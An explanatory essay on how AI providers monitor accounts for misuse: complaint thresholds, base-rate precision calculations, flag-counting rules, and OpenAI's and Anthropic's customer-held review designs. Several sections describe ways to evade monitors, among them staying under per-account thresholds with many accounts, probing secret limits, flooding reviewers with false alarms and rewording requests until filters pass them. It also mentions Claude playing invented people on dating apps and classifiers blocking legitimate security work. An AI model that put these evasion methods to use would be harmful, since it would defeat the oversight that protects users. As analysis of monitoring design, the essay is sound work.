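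Suppose the threshold is 20 and the text is the code of an account that a customer wants to report. The service receives 19 complaints about account K7Q2 but can't read any of them, so it doesn't know that K7Q2 is under suspicion. When the twentieth arrives, the service can read them all. The senders have to be different, so one person who complains 20 times counts once. The complaints must also match exactly, so customers can't describe what happened in their own words. Their software has to reduce each complaint to a fixed form, such as the account's code.

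In 2022, Linsheng Liu and colleagues published a fuller system for encrypted messaging, the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System (FACTS). It targets false stories that spread widely, and it reveals a message and its original sender to the service only after enough recipients complain. The service keeps a large table of zeros and ones. Each message corresponds to a scattered set of entries in the table, and each user may change only a limited set. A user who complains flips one entry that is in both sets from zero to one. When enough of a message's entries have flipped, the message qualifies for review.

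The count is approximate, hence "fuzzy", because complaints about different messages are recorded in the same table. A message's count can include a few flips caused by complaints about other messages, so the method works better for thresholds in the hundreds or thousands than for a threshold of five. Liu and colleagues report that it can handle millions of complaints a day.

Complaint thresholds are weak because cryptography can check that complaints come from different accounts but not that different people own them. The distillers had enough fraudulent accounts that they could have used them to unmask almost anyone under a threshold of a few hundred. A service that counted complaints would have to look for groups of complainants who act in lockstep, without knowing whom they were complaining about. Honest complaints can also mislead, because a true message that offends thousands of people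 could get its sender unmasked as readily as a lie could. That sender may be the person who most needs to stay anonymous.

Complaint counting also works only if somebody notices the harm and minds it. A chatbot conversation usually has one human in it, and if that person is using the model to write spam or plan a break-in, nobody else can object. Even when misuse reaches other people, they may not notice it. Hundreds of users could have complained about the dating apps on which Claude played invented people, but those who believed they were talking to humans had no reason to.

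## How much evidence should be needed before an account is examined?

A service should require more evidence when examining an innocent person's account would do more harm, and less when a missed abuser could do great damage. To apply that rule, it has to know how likely a flagged account is to be abusive. People usually overestimate this likelihood when misuse is rare.

### Why accurate tests flag mostly innocent people

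*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy without considering how common the disease is.

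Axelsson considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving about ten records, would account for about 20 of them. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower error rate and still catch even half of the intrusions.

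The same calculation works for accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 misuse it. A screening classifier flags 99% of the abusive accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. A follow-up test of those flagged accounts then flags 90% of the abusive ones and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Abusive accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | – |
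| Flagged by the classifier | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| Also flagged by the follow-up test | 891 | about 100 | 90% |

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the share of innocent accounts that the test flags,

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When misuse is rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision much more than raising the detection rate does. If a classifier caught all 1,000 abusers but had a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 9% of the accounts it flagged would belong to abusers. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 50%.

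Successful enforcement also lowers the classifier's precision. If the service bans 990 of the 1,000 abusers and no new ones arrive, the same classifier will flag about ten abusive accounts the next month, but still about 10,000 innocent ones. A threshold that was reasonable before the bans would be far too low after them.

Starting from suspicious groups helps because the base rate of abuse is much higher inside them. In a group of 2,000 accounts, 400 of them abusive, the classifier would flag 396 abusive accounts and one or two innocent ones. But the innocent people are in that group because their requests resemble the abusers', which makes them the people a classifier is most likely to misjudge. If it flagged 30% of them, it would produce 480 false positives and precision would fall to 45%.

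### Flags that repeat the same mistake

The rise from 9% to 90% assumes that the follow-up test makes its mistakes independently of the classifier. If the follow-up test flags only 1% of innocent accounts overall but half of those the classifier has already flagged, about 5,000 innocent accounts would remain alongside the 891 abusive ones, and precision would be only 15%. A service can measure the relevant error rate by running the follow-up test on accounts that reviewers have already cleared and calculating the share it flags.

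Apple's claim of one false accusation in a trillion depended on the same assumption. In practice, classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared a Claude model's concern scores with the classifiers' flags across groups of similar conversations and found that the two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers' false positives came in whole groups, including conversations about CVs, security-related programming, Dungeons & Dragons statistics and advice on choosing a profile picture.

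False flags fall repeatedly on the same people, so counting flags can single out people because of their job or hobby. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of conversations about CVs, a careers adviser who helps 100 people a month would collect about ten flags, while a scammer whose messages mostly look ordinary might collect two. A rule to examine any account with five flags would expose the adviser and miss the scammer.

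*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) reports that security engineers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could trigger a banner about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" by doing defensive work, such as assessing a known flaw in a software component or writing a test that feeds a program random input. The warnings slowed responses and sometimes blocked the work entirely.

Anthropic's comparison probably understates the problem. Tamkin and colleagues treated the Claude model's scores as correct, so any mistake the model shared with the classifiers would have looked like agreement. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, so someone who asked only for translations could have continued for months without reaching any threshold based on flags.

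A better rule counts different kinds of evidence. Ten flags for the same reason would count as little more than one, while a flagged conversation and a payment card shared by forty accounts would count as two. A service could also compare people with others who do similar work, so that a security engineer's account would be examined only if its activity was unusual for a security engineer. This protects professionals, but an abuser can imitate them. The state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic detected in 2025 told Claude that they were testing clients' defences, and they might have looked ordinary compared with real testers.

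Under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI vets people who defend computer systems, and its classifiers then block fewer of their requests for tasks such as analysing malicious software. It still blocks requests for things like stealing passwords. The programme reduces false alarms for the people it approves, but they have to give up some privacy by revealing who they are to avoid suspicion.

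### How much harm a miss would do

Suppose p is the probability that an account is misusing the service, H is the harm of missing an abuser, and C is the harm of examining an innocent account. If reviewers leave the account alone, the expected harm is p × H. If they examine it, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Examining does less harm when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to

p > C / (H + C)

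The table sets C at 1 and uses invented values for H.

| Misuse | Harm of a miss (H) | Examine when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.5 | 67% |
| Fraud against customers | 20 | 4.8% |
| Help with a biological weapon | 100,000 | about 0.001% |

Under these values, the classifier's flag alone, with a precision of 9%, would justify examining an account for fraud but not for spam. Examining an account for spam would also require a positive follow-up test, and that would be enough only if the test's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, since 15% is still far below 67%.

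The rule also supports a pseudonym tier, because linking one account's records under a code does much less harm than revealing its owner and contents. If that harm is 0.02 instead of 1, the threshold for spam falls to about 4%. A single flag would then justify looking at the pseudonymous records, but not finding out whose they are.

Biological weapons are different because so few people seek help with them. If ten of the 10 million accounts did, the classifier would still flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, and only about one flagged account in 1,000 would be abusive. Even that proportion is roughly 100 times the threshold in the table, so the rule requires examining every flagged account. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours, or almost a year's work for two reviewers.

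The rule can also justify examining too many accounts. If H were 10 million, the threshold would be one in 10 million. The base rate in this example is one in a million, so the rule would recommend examining every account without waiting for a flag. Setting H to the harm an abuser would probably cause partly addresses this, because most people who ask about a pathogen could not make a weapon from the answer, and the model may refuse to help them. Reading everyone's conversations also does more damage than C multiplied by the number of accounts, because people stop confiding in a service that does so.

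Neither point determines how large H is, and anyone who wants more access can argue for a larger number, so a fixed minimum of evidence is useful alongside the formula. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes one for the company's child-safety work, in which people review content only after a classifier has flagged potential abuse.

Providers adjust their responses to severity. OpenAI reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, and immediately bans the account, whereas Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single sexually explicit conversation. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to a whole model, according to its *GPT-5* system card, a safety report. It turned on extra biological safeguards for the model's reasoning version without definitive evidence that this version could help a novice cause severe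 harm.

The formula leaves out reviewers' time and assumes that examining an abuser prevents all the harm. If a review costs R and prevents a share s of the harm, the condition becomes

p > (C + R) / (s × H + C)

Suppose a review prevents only half of the harm because spammers often return under new accounts. If H is 0.5, the threshold is at least 100% for any R of 0.25 or more, so examining spam accounts by hand is never worthwhile. The service would do better to slow or suspend them automatically, without anyone examining their contents.

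### How long to keep counting

A rule that counts flags also needs a time limit, because every active user eventually collects some. Suppose that each of 10 million innocent accounts holds 50 conversations a week, the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, and reviewers examine any account with three flags. Suppose also that a typical abuser gets one flag a week on average. If all the flags are independent, the results are:

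| Counting period | Innocent accounts with three or more flags | Chance of catching the abuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 200 | 8% |
| 4 weeks | about 11,500 | 76% |
| 13 weeks | about 280,000 | over 99% |
| 52 weeks | about 4.8 million | almost 100% |

Counting for only one week misses most abusers, but keeping the same threshold over a year would expose nearly half of all innocent users to examination. The threshold therefore has to rise as the counting period gets longer.

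Heavy users are also at greater risk of being examined. Someone who holds 250 conversations a week has about an 8% chance of reaching three flags in four weeks, roughly 70 times the chance for someone who holds 50. Measuring flags per 100 conversations would correct for this, but an abuser could then hide by sending more harmless requests. The proxy services that sold access to Claude already mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. A provider could use both the number of flags and the rate, with a lower rate threshold for accounts with many flags.

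Waiting for more evidence can also allow harm to continue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for companies that monitor their networks. Responding to every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", which set how long to wait before responding. The right wait depends on how quickly the harm happens. A spammer can do little extra damage in another week, but some of the break-ins in the 2025 espionage campaign had succeeded before Anthropic finished its investigation. Waiting for a third flag makes little sense when the suspected harm is a biological weapon.

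### What reviewers can handle

Reviewers can carefully examine only a limited number of accounts. At 20 minutes per account, examining every account that the screening classifier flagged in the earlier example would take about 3,700 hours, and examining only those that the follow-up test also flagged would take about 330. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, and thought the officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm if precision were low, even with few enough alarms to investigate them all.

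Abusers can exploit false alarms. Axelsson notes that burglars have long preferred to defeat alarm systems during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. On a chatbot, someone with thousands of cheap accounts could deliberately trigger flags to keep reviewers busy when the real misuse begins.

When there are more flags than reviewers can handle, a service may start with the highest scores and stop when the day ends. The amount of evidence needed then depends on staffing. If the service hires more reviewers, they will examine weaker cases, and more innocent people, even though no one decided to lower the threshold. A written minimum prevents this, because reviewers with spare time still can't open accounts below it.

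### Abusers who stay below the threshold

A threshold on each account limits what an abuser can do with it, so the abuser opens more accounts. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 for each. If a threshold had held each account to 28, Moonshot would have needed about twice as many accounts. This makes evasion more expensive, especially if each account needs its own payment card or phone number. It also creates more accounts that behave alike, which are easier to find in aggregate patterns. A service that is good at finding groups of related accounts therefore has less need for a low threshold on individual accounts.

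Abusers who remain below the threshold are hard to count. In the earlier example, the classifier missed ten abusers among almost 10 million unflagged accounts. A random check of 10,000 unflagged accounts would almost certainly find none of them, and it would expose thousands of unsuspected people to review. Checking accounts that scored just below the threshold is more informative, because misuse is more common among them. If reviewers see a code in place of each account holder's identity, and never look up the identity behind an account they clear, the harm to innocent users is much smaller.

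### What published figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for new images of child sexual abuse, which cannot be found by comparing images with known ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that in a test on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

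That is a large improvement. It nearly halves the reviewers' workload, and the number of innocent images they have to look at falls by an even larger share, because the whole reduction comes from those. But the 48% is a relative figure. If 10% of the old tool's flags were correct, about 19% of the new one's would be, and if 40% were correct, about 77% would be. Companies that tried the classifier early measured different things:

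| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fal | High-confidence flags that reviewers confirmed as new abuse images | 72% |
| invideo AI | Flagged cases that led to a ban | 25% |
| SafetyKit | Cases of drawings or animations sexualising children that the classifier detected | 90% |

Only fal's figure directly measures precision, and it covers just the flags in which the classifier was most confident. More than a quarter of the images reviewers examined from those flags were not confirmed as new abuse images. The invideo AI figure probably understates precision, since a company may have reasons not to ban an account after a correct flag. SafetyKit's figure is a detection rate, which does not measure false alarms.

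These figures come from live services or real cases, and results from a laboratory test set can look much better. If half of the images in a test set show abuse, a classifier with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of 99.9%, compared with 9% among the 10 million accounts above. OpenAI published its classifier with a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it works. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by a group that makes free safety tools, says the card explains why precision on test data can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A service that adopts OpenAI's classifier therefore has to measure precision on its own users.

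Averages can also hide large differences between groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The signal therefore missed abuse images of Black children about 2.5 to 4 times as often. The paper also reports that other developers don't publish model cards for such classifiers, so nobody outside can tell whether competing tools do better.

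### Should a service publish its thresholds?

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, shows how providers usually handle this question. It says that OpenAI may temporarily limit access and review activity "if certain thresholds are met", and that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work. A security engineer who reads it learns that thresholds exist but has no way to judge how close an ordinary week's work comes to them.

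If a service published a limit of 50 suspicious requests a week, a distiller would program each account to send 49. Keeping the limit secret prevents this, but it is weaker protection against large operations, which can find the limit by experiment. Someone with 20,000 accounts could send different numbers of requests from different batches and see which accounts the service bans. The service can make this harder by delaying its bans or varying the limit at random, although with a random limit it would sometimes treat two people differently for doing the same thing.

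Secrecy about thresholds also hinders people who are trying to prevent abuse. OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool that scores text for problems such as harassment. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a participant complains that OpenAI doesn't disclose the scores at which the tool flags text, and suggests returning the threshold with each result. Without it, developers have to guess where to set their own limits. But if anyone could query the tool and see its thresholds, abusers could reword a request until it passed.

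Rules and results are safer to publish than exact scores. A provider can say which kinds of evidence count, how it ranks the severity of different kinds of misuse, how long evidence keeps counting, and what share of flagged accounts its reviewers confirm as misuse. These disclosures don't reveal exactly how many requests an abuser can send before review. An outside inspector who checks the confidential scores would also need a record of every change to them.

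Publishing weaknesses is riskier, because offenders could use figures like those on race in OpenAI's model card to guess which images are likely to get through. Rodriguez and colleagues answer that hiding such gaps doesn't make them go away, and that organisations need the figures to set thresholds and decide when a person should review a case. They say fear of criticism and legal liability is a major reason companies stay silent. OpenAI's card is some evidence that a company can be praised for publishing an unflattering figure.

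Referral counts alone are not enough to judge a monitoring system. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number. The referrals could have come from 250 examined accounts or from 250,000, and those would be very different systems. If OpenAI also published how many accounts its staff had examined and how many had proved innocent, outsiders could calculate the system's precision without learning its thresholds.

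## Who should hold the data, the keys and the task of review?

An AI provider normally stores the conversations, holds the keys that encrypt them, and employs the people who read the flagged ones. In 2026 Anthropic's business customers objected to this, and OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system that moves most of the work to the customer. These systems suit cases in which the customer is a victim, such as when someone steals its password, but they work badly when the customer is the abuser.

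### The 30-day rule

Detecting misuse that builds up over days or across accounts requires stored records, but a zero data retention contract forbids storing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even for businesses that had zero data retention on everything else. The rule applied wherever Anthropic offered the models, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which resell access to Claude, the cloud company kept the records.

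Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that no single request reveals, such as state espionage and data extortion campaigns. It later added that criminals had stolen business customers' credentials, and that such theft is hard to notice without watching for abnormal traffic. Thirty days is an ordinary period, and OpenAI also keeps logs of most developers' requests for up to 30 days. But OpenAI let approved businesses opt out, which Anthropic no longer allowed for these models.

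The customers' objections were mainly about their duties to other people. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and described what it heard:

- A business that lets another company hold its data has to tell its own customers and rewrite contracts.
- Some rules tightly restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. An Anthropic reviewer isn't cleared for it, however trustworthy.
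- Businesses doubted that Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their own regulators' standards.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would breach privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR lets a company store data on another's behalf under the right contract. But if a hospital needs a year of legal work before it can use the models, the effect can be the same as a ban.

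Each objection concerns a different job. A bank might let software scan its records but not let a stranger read them, or it might allow both if the records never leave its own cloud account.

### OpenAI's design: the customer keeps the content and OpenAI gets an alert

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. The company's announcement and its implementation guide, which Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* summarises, describe the following flow:

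1. A business with zero data retention sends a request. OpenAI's model answers, and classifiers check that one exchange, as they did before.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for more scrutiny, or a sampling rule happens to pick it, the software encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
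4. Automated checks look at related exchanges together and search for a pattern.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category of the suspected misuse and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the content even then, but the customer can investigate and may share records to support an appeal.

When the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.

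The sampling rule in step 2 matters because some misuse looks harmless, so no classifier would refer it. Suppose the rule picks one exchange in 100. An account that sends 850 requests a day, the average in Alibaba's distillation operation, would leave about 255 records in a month, plenty to reveal a repeated template. An account that sends six requests a day would leave only about two records.

OpenAI has a second version, Private Retention, for cases where it withdraws zero data retention from a customer on a particular model. OpenAI then stores the encrypted records on its own infrastructure, and nobody reviews them unless the law requires it. Convective points out that the two versions involve different kinds of trust, because customer storage keeps the data out of OpenAI's possession, while encryption in OpenAI's storage only restricts access to data OpenAI holds.

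### Anthropic's design: the customer gets the flags

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026. It consists of three options that a business can turn on separately: its own storage, its own encryption keys, and review without Anthropic staff. With all three on, it works like this:

1. Claude answers a request, and the activity data goes into the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, access rules and audit logs.
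2. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.
3. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, who read whatever they need to and decide what to do.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud company for the storage. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic presumably needs a minimum retention period, since its software can't compare new traffic with records that the customer has deleted.

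| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Whose keys protect them | Anthropic's, with customer keys as an option for some | OpenAI's and, if turned on, the customer's | The customer's |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI as category and severity | The customer |
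| Who may read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research describes the original dispute as one about evidence. Both companies rely on alerts, but Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Gogia also notes that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something, so investigation has moved to the customer. By September Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI, with a design that sends the alert to the customer too.

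### What had shipped by December 2026

On 22 September, OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers, the businesses that build its models into their own software. The white paper it had promised for that month exists, and OpenAI's developer documentation refers customers to the paper's appendix for details of Private Retention.

Anthropic has been slower. It aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available during the autumn. Its help page *Covered Models*, which lists models released up to 9 November, still describes the rollout as upcoming. Its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes the rollout as under way for eligible customers, but filling in the form doesn't guarantee access.

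Until the system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because checks on single requests miss misuse that spans sessions. That gap has existed for these customers since September, on newer models than the one that prompted the rule. Anthropic evidently decided that approved businesses were a tolerable risk for a few months, or that losing them to OpenAI would be worse.

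### Software still has to read what staff cannot

Both designs keep the content from the provider's employees but not from its software, which has to read a conversation to judge it. Encryption protects a record in storage, but while the software reads it, the plain text is in a computer's memory, and whoever controls that computer could copy it. During that time, keeping the content from employees depends on rules about who may log in.

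Confidential computing is meant to replace those rules with hardware. The program runs in a sealed trusted execution environment, like the one Google uses for Recorder transcripts, and the processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip.

Users also need to know that they are really talking to such a machine, and remote attestation is the method for checking this from a distance. A small company called sol pbc makes a journal app that can send work to a model running in Microsoft's cloud. As jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, explain, the app checks the machine before it sends anything:

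1. The app asks the machine for evidence that the hardware has signed.
2. It checks the signature of AMD, the processor's maker, on a report about the processor. It refuses processors whose built-in software is too old.
3. It checks a fresh signed statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and similar evidence from NVIDIA for the graphics chip that runs the model.
4. It compares the results with values built into the app's open-source release, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly issuing a new version.
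5. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The encrypted connection is also tied to that particular machine, so an impostor can't borrow its evidence and collect the data elsewhere.

Safety monitoring could use the same steps. A bank's key service would release the key to its stored records only to a machine that proved it was running the agreed safety program. That program could then read a month of traffic, but no employee of the bank or the provider could. An outside auditor could confirm this.

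Attestation yields a fingerprint of the software, so the auditor could confirm which program ran. Someone would still have to read the code to judge whether the program was any good. Providers won't want to publish detection code, but they could let an auditor inspect it in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the approved version.

The auditor would mostly need to check the program's output. If there are ten categories of alert and four levels of severity, there are 40 possible alerts, and each carries at most log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits of information. That is little more than one letter of the alphabet, so a program that outputs only these alerts can hardly leak a prompt. But an alert can still do harm, because "Biological weapons, high severity" beside the name of a drug company is damaging even if it is wrong.

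Sealed software is also awkward to run. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Detection software has to change whenever abusers do, and each change produces a new fingerprint. New defences arrive late if customers must approve every version, but if their systems approve versions automatically, the provider could send one that reveals more. When something goes wrong inside the sealed environment, the provider's engineers can't open it to find out why.

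The method also does not remove the need for trust. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists hardware makers, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the parties that users still rely on. Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI clouds. OpenAI began testing its own, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company is still adding the specialised computing capacity it needs and has given no date for general release.

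### A stolen key

Suppose a criminal finds a bank's API key, the password its software uses to reach a model, and uses it to write malicious code. The bank is the best judge of this case because its staff know that the key belongs to a program that drafts letters to customers and has never written code. They can also replace the key within minutes. The provider would notice the change in use but couldn't easily tell a thief from a new project. Anthropic's decision to send flags to the customer looks right in this case, provided that somebody reads them.

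The designs also give the thief something new to steal. Under zero data retention no conversations were kept, but now a month of the bank's prompts could be stored in its cloud account. When a company uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through Amazon or Google, the tool uses the company's cloud credentials. If one of those logins also opens the storage, a thief who steals it could read the prompts and delete the evidence. A careful bank would keep the records in a separate account that everyday logins can't reach.

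A thief with keys from ten companies is harder to catch, since each company sees only a tenth of the activity. OpenAI could notice ten alerts of the same category from ten customers in one afternoon. If alerts go only to the customers, no one can compare them. The provider's software could, but only by using some information from one bank's traffic when it checks another's, which banks may well refuse.

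### A dishonest employee

A chemist at a drug company might use the company's account to plan how to make a poison. The company's security staff know what the chemist's job involves, but a reviewer at the provider would have to guess. Anthropic notes that large businesses have long monitored their own staff for this kind of risk.

Review by the customer fails if the dishonest employee is the one who receives the flags. A large bank can send them to two departments, but in a small firm the person who set up the cloud account may also hold the keys and read the alerts. The provider could reduce this risk without seeing any content by counting unopened flags and telling a second contact at the company when the number grows.

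Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that security teams at regulated firms now have an alert queue to staff. A bank can do that, but a school with one technician probably can't, and alerts don't protect anyone if nobody reads them.

Customer-held review also changes who can read an employee's conversations. Suppose Lena Brandt's school buys Claude under a business contract, and Lena asks it how to resign mid-year. Under the June rule, a stranger at Anthropic might conceivably have read that after a flag. If the school holds the logs and the keys, its managers can read it, and her head teacher is much more of a threat to Lena than a stranger is. The designs protect the customer's secrets from the provider, but in most businesses the customer is the employer. Employees need the same limits on their managers that the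 customers demanded of Anthropic, including a written trigger for review and a log of who looked.

### A customer that is the abuser

If the customer is running the scam, sending it the flags warns it that it has been noticed and shows it which behaviour the software picked up. It can then adjust until the flags stop, so keeping the thresholds secret achieves little. OpenAI's design has the same flaw, since the customer gets the full alert while OpenAI gets only a summary.

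OpenAI's design is better in one respect, because OpenAI learns that something is wrong even if the customer doesn't report it. Anthropic's announcement describes no such alert to Anthropic. But Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to customers on the temporary zero-retention arrangement, so it can act on what its real-time classifiers detect.

Vetting is the main defence in both cases. OpenAI approves businesses before it gives them zero data retention, and Anthropic checks their eligibility. The distillers' thousands of fake accounts would presumably have failed such a check, but vetting works less well when it is left to companies further down the chain. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, so some of the vetting falls to companies that want to sell subscriptions. The platform behind the chikungunya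 request is an example of the danger, because it hid its users' questions behind a zero data retention service.

A customer that stores the evidence can tamper with it. OpenAI tells customers not to delete records early, but an abuser would ignore that. OpenAI's index should at least show that a record is missing, which is suspicious in itself. If the index also held a fingerprint of each record, OpenAI could tell whether a record submitted in an appeal matched the one its software wrote.

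### Acting on an alert that nobody can check

Under Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan, an employee would have looked at the matching pictures before reporting anyone. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff never see the flagged content and must use a customer's name, a category and a severity to decide whether to cut off a business.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, ten of them abusive, and in one month its software flags 90% of the abusive ones and 0.5% of the rest. It would flag nine abusers and about 50 innocent businesses, a precision of about 15%. Cutting off everyone flagged would be indefensible, particularly if a hospital were among them, but ignoring the alerts would let the nine abusers it caught carry on.

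The provider does know how the customer pays, how much traffic the customer sends and when, and whether the customer shares a payment card or an internet address with accounts the provider has already banned. It can measure the software's error rates by sending invented conversations, some abusive and some innocent, through test accounts. A stronger model could also give a second opinion inside the same sealed system, although two models may well make the same mistakes. For most alerts, a sensible response is to ask the customer for an explanation and slow its traffic in the meantime.

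Appeals are a limited safeguard. A customer contests an alert by showing OpenAI the flagged content, but a law firm may have no right to show anyone a client's documents. The businesses with the strongest reasons for zero data retention are therefore the least able to defend themselves against a false alert. An abuser who doesn't care about confidentiality can submit a selection of harmless records with a plausible explanation. An independent reviewer, cleared to see the material and acceptable to both sides, would help honest customers and could limit its report to the provider to whether the alert was justified.

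Under a policy called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have people read it. This is an escalation to the account tier, and OpenAI has published the trigger, at least in outline. OpenAI must tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an innocent business but gives a guilty one time to leave. Advance notice therefore works better for ending misuse than for gathering evidence, since a warned abuser is unlikely to supply much afterwards.

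For the most serious categories, that may not be good enough. If the alert concerns a biological weapon, a provider that can only suspend the account will never learn what the customer was making or how far it had got. A better arrangement would allow the customer's records to be opened without its consent if an outside party, such as a judge, agreed that the evidence was strong enough. This would require a third key, held by neither the provider nor the customer, and regulated customers would want to know who held it.

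### Consumer accounts

None of this applies to people on ordinary personal chatbot plans. Anthropic already stored their conversations, so the June rule changed nothing for them. OpenAI's zero data retention never covered the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, and its new system doesn't cover them either. Faisal adds that OpenAI trains its models on these conversations unless the user opts out, but doesn't train on business data by default.

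Commercial pressure explains part of the difference, since a bank can refuse to sign a contract, which gives it more leverage than a teacher who can only cancel a subscription. But customer-held review also makes little sense for one person. Lena has no cloud account to keep logs in and no security team, so a flag about her account would go to her, the person under suspicion. That works if a thief is using her password. Otherwise it has the same problem as review by an abusive customer, who would be judging their own misuse, and individual users aren't vetted first.

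Sealed processing could carry over to personal accounts, because it doesn't need the user to store or review anything. A consumer's app can check a machine's evidence automatically, as sol pbc's journal does. OpenAI may be heading that way. Its recruitment notice *Software Engineer, Private Computing* lists confidential computing and end-to-end encryption among the technologies the team uses for ChatGPT and future consumer devices. A sealed system would still have to pass some cases to a human reviewer, who would work for the provider if the account is personal.

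## How is staff access to accounts limited and recorded?

Good controls on staff access let an employee open a user's account only for a written reason that a colleague has checked, and they keep a record of each access that the employee can't change. Twitter and ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, each lacked some of these controls, and employees used the gaps to look up critics and journalists.

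### Insider abuse at Twitter and ByteDance

Ali Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer at Twitter, responsible for keeping the service running. According to US prosecutors, he opened the private data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 while working for Saudi officials. Saudi police had already asked Twitter for information about at least 33 of the account holders. Email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses can be enough to find a dissident. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia after managers at Twitter confronted him. A second employee, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships in the Middle East and accepted a luxury watch and cash in return for information about critics of the Saudi government. A US jury convicted him in 2022.

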